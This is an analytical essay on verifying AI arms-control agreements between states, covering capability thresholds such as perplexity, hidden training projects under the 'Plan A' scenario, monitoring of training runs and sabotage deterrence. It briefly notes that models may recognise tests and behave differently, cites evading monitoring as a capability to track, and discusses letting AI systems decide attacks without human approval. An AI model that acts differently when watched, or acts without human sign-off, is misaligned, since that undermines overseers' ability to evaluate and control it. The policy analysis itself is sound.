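A test shows only that a model can do at least as much as it did during the test. A government that wanted a low score could give its model less time to reason, which puts many tasks out of reach, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues point out in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes any evaluation weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold.

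The people who run these tests are not confident in them either. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

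### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

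They wanted to measure progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what AI models can do comes from one simple process, learning to predict text, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict it.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose that the next four tokens in a passage are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity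 of 2. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Developers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. In the example it falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

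These small differences add up over a long text. If the figures are natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for a later model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. Over a program of 100 tokens, the gap of 0.23 per token adds up to 23, so the later model would have given the actual program a probability about ten billion (e²³) times as high.

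Perplexity has aged better than exam scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues against relying on perplexity alone but thinks it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

As an arms control proposal, though, OpenAI's plan lacks most of what the five-part test requires. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and such a rule could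 hold a company back for years if monitoring did not improve.

A more basic problem for military purposes is that their limit compares AI with people rather than with a rival's AI. Two governments could both stay below it while one gained a militarily significant lead.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

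The first is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not register reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that comes later. Kaplan's examples use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

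| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty that forbade any log-perplexity below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

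In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress even less, since companies that could not improve pretraining would put all their effort into the later stages.

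Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number without changing what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the related problem that companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model might have a total loss of 76 on a passage of 100 tokens, or 0.76 per token. If the developer divides the same passage into 84 longer tokens and the model predicts the text as well as before, the loss becomes 76/84, or about 0.90 per token. A model that could make discoveries in mathematics would then have a score close to GPT-4's.

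Inspectors could prevent this trick by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would still need a text that neither side had trained on, and permission to run both sides' models on it. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their models on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast their losses fell but not the losses themselves.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but a treaty would also have to specify what happens when a model passes one limit and stays below the others.

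### Turning a lead into months

A general would find it hard to say whether a lead of 0.05 in log-perplexity was dangerous. A lead in months is easier to think about, and the conversion is simple:

months of lead = 12 × gap in score / gain in score per year

Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index merges 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress (12 × 5/14).

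By 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, so Anthropic did not keep this lead for four months. The conversion from points to months gives the time that past progress would have taken to cover five points. It does not predict when a particular rival will catch up, because that rival may already have a better model almost ready.

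The result also depends on the assumed pace of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about Anthropic's version of the index, uses a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, five points would represent only nine weeks of progress, though the two versions may not have the same scale. Companies also speed up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

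OpenAI's perplexity figures show a much larger change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken more than three years at the old rate but takes five to six months at the new one.

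So a treaty that had allowed four-month leads since 2024 would now allow a much bigger gap in ability. At the old rate, a four-month lead amounted to about 0.007 in log-perplexity, less than a tenth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the new rate, it amounts to 0.052, nearly two-thirds of that difference.

Not everyone accepts that the new rate will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the bend in the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code was small. Another forum writer, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. If gw is right, part of the sevenfold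 acceleration comes from one company catching up, and the pace should slow once it has caught up.

Even with an accurate pace, a single score leaves out much that a military planner would want to know. Pruet and colleagues suggest also tracking how much useful output a country's computers can produce at a given quality, and how quickly its government could redirect them in an emergency. A country that can run a million copies of a slightly weaker model may get more from AI than one that can run ten thousand copies of the best model.

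An average can also hide a lead in the one ability that matters. Pruet and colleagues note that models have tended to improve at mathematics, writing and programming together, which supports using a single index. But they also describe "spiky" AI, with extraordinary ability in narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as an example.

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. A company can therefore train and test a powerful model without releasing it, so a model's absence from public rankings does not mean that it lacks military value. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts also included three Anthropic models from August, September and November that the company had not released, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Outsiders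 know about these models because the companies disclosed them, but a government breaking a treaty would not disclose its models.

### How better science could expose submarines

To decide how large a lead in models is significant, one has to work out how it would affect weapons and how those weapons would affect the balance between states. Pruet and colleagues do this for nuclear submarines. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their submarines to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, because an enemy can't destroy the submarines without finding them.

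Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as it does now. By 2040 it would have made a century's progress at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build went on its first patrol, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired.

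One possible route is through superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Sensors made from them can detect the slight magnetic disturbance around a metal hull, but they are hard to use at sea because they must be kept extremely cold. AI might help chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could let a navy spread large numbers of these sensors across an ocean. AI could also help separate a submarine's signal from the noise. When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in superconductors from this kind of work, and the paper offered the tenfold speed-up as an illustration, not a forecast.

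The example does allow a rough calculation of what a lead is worth. While the lead lasts,

extra progress = (leader's speed-up − follower's speed-up) × length of lead

If a secret model makes one country's research ten times as fast while its rival continues at the ordinary pace, the country gains three extra years of progress in four months. But a rival four months behind would have a model nearly as good. If that model made the rival's research eight times as fast, the leader would gain only eight months over the same period. If AI speeds up the leader's research by 10 per cent and the rival's not at all, the leader gains 12 days.

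Three years of extra science would still not destroy a fleet. Suppose that the United States has ten submarines at sea and that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance with each, the chance of finding all ten is about 35 per cent. Britain may have only one missile submarine on patrol, so for Britain those chances are 50 and 90 per cent. A sensor that hardly affected American retaliation could threaten Britain's, so the two allies would need different thresholds. (The calculation treats each search as independent, although a sensor that can find one submarine may well find them all.)

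The attacker would also have to build the sensors, test them against real submarines, install them across an ocean and be able to sink every submarine they detected at nearly the same time. Other navies would have a fair chance of noticing this work. Harold Brown's double bind may therefore apply to the sensors even where it does not apply to the model that helped to design them.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

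Two views of AI progress imply very different thresholds. In the first view, ability rises gradually with resources, so a country that is slightly ahead has a slight advantage. In the second, ability jumps at certain points, and whoever reaches one first can dominate everyone else. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays on rapid AI progress, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, for examples of how a small early lead might become decisive.

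Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, hold the gradual view. They call AI a "normal technology" and argue that slow adoption limits the value of a lead in models. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that he thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed it.

Slow adoption does not always shrink a lead, however. If one country gets a model in January 2027, its rival gets an equal one in May, and each takes five years to turn it into working sensors, the first will have its sensors in January 2032 and the rival in May 2032, still four months apart. But the rival has five years in which it might notice the work and respond. The two countries are also unlikely to take exactly the same time, and if the rival needs only four years, it will finish eight months ahead. So Narayanan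 and Kapoor have a strong case where military value depends on building things and retraining people, because small differences in how well countries do that can outweigh a few months' lead in models.

The best reply is that AI may also speed up adoption, or may improve itself so that the lead grows. In November 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* brought forward its forecasts for automated AI research, which would make a growing lead more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, in a passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, that AI might slow scientific research if it let scientists get better predictions out of wrong theories and so keep those theories for longer. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in the submarine example.

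In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues still called it an open question whether AI could make truly new discoveries. OpenAI's results have since shown that it can in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about sensors, because engineers with a new superconductor must still manufacture it and take it to sea, whereas a proof can be published as soon as it is finished.

Planning might also produce a sudden advantage. Suppose that one army's AI can reliably work out the consequences of a plan ten moves ahead, and its enemy's AI only eight. If the first army sets a trap that closes on the ninth move, its enemy's AI will not foresee it. An earlier improvement from six moves to seven might have made no difference, because no useful trap closed on the seventh move. Pruet and colleagues use this argument to show why steady growth in computing power might suddenly create new military options. The argument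 works best for problems with clear rules, such as moving supplies. In a battle, bad information may prevent either side from looking eight moves ahead.

The two views also imply different incentives for the country that is behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, that country loses more by attacking its rival's AI projects than by waiting, but attacking first looks more attractive if it expects AI to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. A treaty would therefore need a threshold that both governments trusted, because a country that considered its own four-month lead harmless could still frighten its rival into attacking.

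In practice the threshold would have to be set for the military use of AI that takes the least time to prepare. A four-month lead is long enough to prepare a cyber attack, but it would matter much less for undersea sensors that take years to build. If negotiators set a strict limit for hacking and a looser one for general ability, a model that came near the looser limit would probably have passed the strict one already, provided models keep improving at most things at once.

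## Whether a hidden AI project could be found in time to respond

A government that discovers a rival's secret AI project needs time to choose a response and carry it out. If a four-month lead is long enough to prepare a cyber attack, a discovery in the fifth month may come after the attack. The time left to respond depends largely on whether the government discovers the project before or after the model is finished.

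### Before and after the model is finished

If the other side stops a training run before it ends, the violator does not get the finished model. It may keep some of its progress, because developers save copies of a model during training, but it would need other chips and more time to continue from the last copy.

A finished model is much harder to take away. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy even the largest open models in under 15 minutes. After that, the violator still has the model even if the data centre is closed. Monitoring that catches a run only at this stage "provides information, not a warning", according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026).

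Daley's claim is too strong for slow military uses such as undersea sensors, and an owner who lost the data centre would struggle to run thousands of copies at once. But it is nearly right for a cyber attack that takes eight weeks to prepare.

Using more chips makes a hidden run easier to find, but it also shortens the run. Suppose that 10,000 H100-equivalents are working towards 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes them nine and a half months, and that intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering the site. If deciding and responding take three months, the agencies have to find it in the first six and a half. The chance of that is

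1 − 0.9^6.5 ≈ 0.50

Now suppose that the violator uses 20,000 chips and that this makes the site twice as conspicuous, so the chance of missing it each month falls from 0.9 to 0.9², or 0.81. The run takes only four and three-quarter months, which leaves one and three-quarters in which to find it:

1 − 0.81^1.75 ≈ 0.31

The chance of discovering the site at some point during the run is about 63 per cent in both cases. But the larger site is less likely to be discovered in time, and with more than about 32,000 chips the run is over in less than three months, so no discovery during the run comes early enough. On these assumptions, a cheater with plenty of chips should use them all at once. (The calculation is harsh on the intelligence agencies, because it gives them no chance to notice the violator collecting the chips and equipping the building.)

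### How much China could hide under Plan A

The most detailed analysis of a hidden project is in *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China trace existing chips, jointly control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

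The group estimated that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. This assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan were competent. The median, before allowing for the chance that someone would detect the project later, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. In the branch of the scenario where China tries this, the secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent.

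Summaries of the plan give different figures. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He then supposes that China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent. That share is about the top of the group's range and twice its median, and would be 3 million H100-equivalents, not 1.5 million. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent presumably includes universities and small companies that are hiding nothing.

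Past smuggling suggests that even 1.4 per cent may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total. The world had about 20 million leading AI chips at the time, so if each counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, the median is about 3 per cent of them. Indictments and news reports pointed to nearly 300,000, less than half the median.

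However, smuggling chips past export controls is easier than hiding them under Plan A. Many of the smuggled chips probably went to ordinary Chinese companies, where inspectors could find them once a treaty granted access.

### Why the hidden project might need a decade

With half a million H100-equivalents, the secret project could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. The harder part would be the research needed to get from the models that existed when the deal began to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI systems to do most of this research, improving their successors faster and faster in what they call an intelligence explosion. Both these systems and their experiments would need chips.

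The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing capacity makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for larger cuts,

slowdown = 6^x, where x = log₁₀(open projects' chips / hidden project's chips)

About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as many as a secret project with 500,000. That makes x about 2.3, and the secret project would move about 62 times slower than an unrestricted race would have. The table gives the results for secret projects of other sizes, and its last two columns use the best guess of six.

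| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Times slower (80 per cent interval) | Time needed if the open race takes a year | Time needed if the open race takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 (18 to 120) | 62 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 (10 to 44) | 26 years | 7 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 (7 to 25) | 16 years | 4 years |

Alexander reports the group's estimate that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need somewhat more than a decade. That is consistent with an open race taking about a year. If an open race would take only three months, a hidden project at the top of the range might need four years, which is shorter than the ten-year deal the plan proposes.

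The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- China has not been setting chips aside for more than a year before the deal.
- The world's computing capacity grows about tenfold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029.
- Spies do not steal better models from the open projects, and the secret project cannot learn much by training on those models' outputs.
- The open projects improve mostly by adding chips, so they discover few methods that a small project could copy.
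- Inspectors get better tools during the 2030s, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their secrets.

The forecasters admit that they had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. They list model theft and training on models' outputs among the questions that need more research. They may also have left out chip wear, which favours their conclusion. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that AI chips may mostly wear out after about five years, so a project that needed ten years would have to obtain new chips in secret.

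### Leaked methods and ambiguous evidence

Plan A makes all AI research public so that no company or government can keep a dangerous discovery to itself, but this also gives any secret project access to every discovery. Several readers thought researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One of them wanted the treaty to restrict publication, as governments have long done with military radar.

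Suppose the open projects publish a method that makes research ten times as efficient, but agree not to use it because it is dangerous. A cheater with 500,000 H100-equivalents can now do what previously took 5 million. If an open race would have taken a year, the cheater's time falls from 62 years to about ten under the sixfold rule. A second discovery of the same size would bring it below two years.

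The group replies that methods spread to secret projects but chips do not. Its plan therefore slows research into methods and lets the open projects advance by adding chips. It also steers companies towards improvements that work only on a large scale. One reader thought that about 90 per cent of past progress in methods had come from such improvements. If so, leaks would help a small project much less than the calculation suggests, although a single discovery that also works on a small scale would be enough to remove this protection.

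Restricting publication would not remove the problem. Another reader noted that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of an efficient method, and either could use it in secret.

One critic preferred destroying the chip factories and many of the existing chips, because governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. He put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70 per cent. One of the people who wrote the plan replied that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a decisive lead if nobody else had many chips. Wiesner made the same argument about hidden missiles.

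The same critic doubted that regulators would act on the evidence they had. He imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the model has become more intelligent, though the usual tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

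This story is about a declared project, where inspectors can at least ask to see the data. A hidden project would leave weaker clues, such as missing chips or an unexplained power line. The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is for chips that China could acquire without leaving *unambiguous* evidence, so the United States might suspect a much smaller diversion. Those suspicions would help only if it acted on them, and it took about five years to raise with Russia its first suspicions about the 9M729 missile.

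In the scenario, the group estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down might be enough of a victory for China. But the treaty slows America down whether or not China cheats, and getting caught could end the treaty, so the objection is a better argument for signing than for cheating.

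The value of winning is a bigger problem for the group's conclusion. If a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of winning and is caught the rest of the time, cheating is still worthwhile on average when victory is worth more than nine times what the government would lose if caught. If half of the failed projects are never caught, the threshold falls to four and a half times. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world might easily value victory that highly.

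### If AI develops faster or slower

Kokotajlo's median estimate in mid-2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In an update on 10 November 2026, his group moved its forecasts earlier. Everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

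A faster timetable would shorten the estimated time a hidden project needs, for two reasons. First, an agreement that began a year earlier would start with fewer chips in the world. If the total grows by the same percentage each year, from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029, it reaches about 93 million at the start of 2028. A secret project with 500,000 chips would then be 34 times slower than the open race, instead of 62 times. Second, the open race itself could be shorter. If it took three months, the secret project would need about eight and a half years.

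A hidden project could also start with models that already do much of the research, which would leave it less to do. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring the declared data centres would take a year or two to get ready. If the group's new forecast is right, that equipment might not be ready until after the models it was meant to monitor have been built.

In a debate on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. On his view, a secret project is unlikely to produce anything decisive in the next few years, so the other side would have longer to find it.

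But the treaty would also have to last longer. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year from 2027, it would fall by a factor of about 8,000 by 2040, and a task that needed 500,000 chips in 2027 would need only 61. A treaty that restricted research would slow these gains, but the restrictions would have to last well over a decade. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, although the START treaties lasted decades.

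If the faster forecast is right, the United States and China may not have time to start monitoring before it is needed. They would have time under the slower forecast, but would have to keep the threshold up to date for much longer.

### Why better monitoring may not give earlier warning

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, starts from a less ambitious agreement than Plan A. In his reference case, the United States and China may train models of any size, but must declare training runs above a size threshold in advance and let the other side monitor them. An undeclared run above the threshold is a violation.

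Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip counts and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what would happen after one.

This would require each side to give up the ability to surprise the other, but not to stop development. Daley thinks both might accept it if neither expected a short lead to last. But a government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival notice. The faster forecasts therefore make warning more valuable to the country that is behind, but may make the country that is ahead less willing to provide it.

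Daley's main argument is that fear of spying, limited access and demands for certainty reinforce one another. Suppose the joint body asks for hourly records of chip use. These would also show how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how reliable its chips are, so its government offers monthly totals instead. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so the total might arrive after the run had ended. Opponents of the treaty in the other country point to this gap and demand inspectors inside the data centre, which makes the laboratory's government more worried about spying.

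An AI system that finds signs of a forbidden training run in sparse records may also work out a laboratory's plans from them, especially if it can combine them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from the same records five years later with newer AI systems. It may therefore offer less data to a rival with better tools.

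The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven fits Daley's account, but the cycle does not always prevent inspections. The Soviet Union later accepted American inspectors at a missile plant. A large data centre would be a harder case because it may serve a laboratory's customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at the same time.

Daley calls his first remedy filterability. Monitors should be able to tell whether a run complies without learning anything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. For example, devices on a data centre's network cables could send out only hashes of the traffic. Auditors could then choose a few hashes at random and examine the matching data inside the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability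 would work across a whole treaty with a hostile state.

Daley also wants the two countries to jointly test possible ways of cheating before their negotiating positions harden. Opponents would then find it harder to block an agreement by raising a new hypothetical way to cheat each time one came close. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas later used to verify the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and Daley knows that an agreement on AI cannot wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

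### What the other side could do

Daley wants the consequences of a violation to rise in steps, beginning with closer inspection. If the treaty already lets inspectors visit at short notice, they could reach a suspicious site within days and might stop a training run before it finished. They would also gather better evidence than the ambiguous clue that prompted the visit, which could shorten the argument over what to do next. But the violator can stall, and only needs to do so until the model is finished. If inspectors arrive after the violator has copied the model elsewhere, they may prove the violation, but the violator will still have the model.

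Sanctions are slower. Daley mentions suspending access to each other's markets, which two governments could announce in a day, but the suspension might take months or years to hurt. It would punish the violator and so might deter others, if the governments could keep it up, which Iklé doubted, but it would not remove the model. Cutting off chips comes closer to denying the violator the benefit of cheating, because the secret project would eventually have to replace its worn-out hardware, but this would have little effect on a project that finished within a year or two.

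The injured country could also resume its own development, which can be fast because the open projects have so many more chips. In theory, 100 million H100-equivalents could do in about seven hours what 500,000 hidden ones do in 60 days. Nobody could organise a run across all 100 million so quickly, but even a hundredth of them would be twice what the violator had. If the fear is that a rival will gain a military lead, catching up denies the rival most of the benefit.

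For those who fear superintelligence itself, this response is a disaster because it restarts the race that Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to prevent. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, argues that Plan A would also make such a race far more dangerous. Under the plan, the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses Forethought's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

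Plan A tries to prevent this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other side. A country that detected a violation could immediately stop sending the messages and then destroy the other side's data centres.

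Davidson doubts this would be fast enough. If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied out its models and methods. It could also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, but that removes only the danger of troops defending them.

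Davidson is even less sure that the injured country would carry out its threat. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. China could instead hold back, keep what it had and join the race. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems decide to attack without human approval. That would remove the delay of waiting for approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone had checked it.

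The threat also works poorly against a secret site. Destroying declared data centres leaves the hidden chips untouched, and if both sides lost their declared data centres, a project that began with 0.25 per cent of the world's capacity might have a large share of what was left. Its share would depend on how much computing power each side had kept in reserve.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, argue that states could deter one another by threatening sabotage, even without a treaty. In their view, a country about to gain superintelligence threatens every other country, whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. Its rivals may then threaten to disrupt the project, by methods ranging from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging the data centre.

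Secret sabotage could deny the cheater the benefit if it spoiled the model before anyone had a working copy. It would also avoid a public confrontation, but the attacker would first need access to the project's computers, which might take weeks or months to gain. Stuxnet took that kind of preparation and still only delayed Iran's enrichment programme. A missile strike is faster once the data centre has been located. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a war far worse than the loss of a lead in AI.

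Neither method works against a project that nobody has found or a model that its owner has already copied to several places. The threat might still deter a government from training openly, but it would also give that government a stronger reason to train in secret. The government would have a reason to refuse inspections too, because a list of its data centres, with their power supplies and weak points, is what a saboteur would need.

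## Reducing what a violator could gain

A government that cannot stop or punish a violation in time can still try to make it matter less. In the five-part test, this raises the size of the smallest violation that would change the balance, so monitors only need to catch larger violations. It also makes deterrence easier. If the gain from cheating falls to a tenth of the loss from being caught, a chance of detection just over 9 per cent is enough to deter it.

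### Why submarines made hidden missiles matter less

Hidden Soviet missiles were less of a threat to the United States because it kept many of its own missiles out of their reach. By 1967 it had 41 submarines with 16 nuclear missiles each. With half of the submarines at sea, about 320 missiles would survive an attack on every silo, airfield and port in the country, even if the Soviets had a few hundred more missiles than SALT II allowed. This protection didn't depend on warning time, because the submarines would already be at sea when a violation began.

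Hiding weapons can make a treaty harder to verify, though. A truck carrying a missile through a forest is hard to find, which makes it hard both to destroy and to count. Submarines largely avoided this problem because each took years to build in one of a few shipyards that satellites could photograph. The two sides could therefore count each other's submarines without being able to find them at sea.

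A cushion against cheating protects against only some violations. American submarines made extra missiles nearly worthless to the Soviets, but a secret breakthrough in undersea sensors could have removed that protection even without any extra missiles.

### Patches, backups and manual controls

Faster patching works best against attacks that spread from one computer to the next. WannaCry needed the same flaw in every computer it entered, so if owners had patched 99 in every 100, it would have had at most about a hundredth as many possible victims. An intruder with a particular target may need only one unpatched computer. On a network of 200, each with a 1 per cent chance of lacking the fix, the chance that at least one lacks it is

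1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and no fix exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Backups limit the damage from an attack, whichever flaw the attacker used. NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the directory that Maersk's network used to recognise its users and computers. One copy survived because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline. That copy helped Maersk reinstall some 45,000 computers in about ten days. Maersk would have been safer if it had deliberately kept a copy offline.

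Manual controls limited the damage from the Ukrainian power cut of December 2015. About 225,000 customers lost electricity, but crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours.

A fallback can raise the threshold, as the railway example shows. The defender's reserves need two days by train to reach a port that would fall after three. If an attack disables the signalling computers and staff get the trains moving without them after six hours, the reserves have 66 hours left for a 48-hour journey. They arrive in time if the trains run at about 73 per cent of their usual speed or better. Keeping the computers down for a week would then not change the result. But this works only if the railway has kept enough people who know how to run it by hand.

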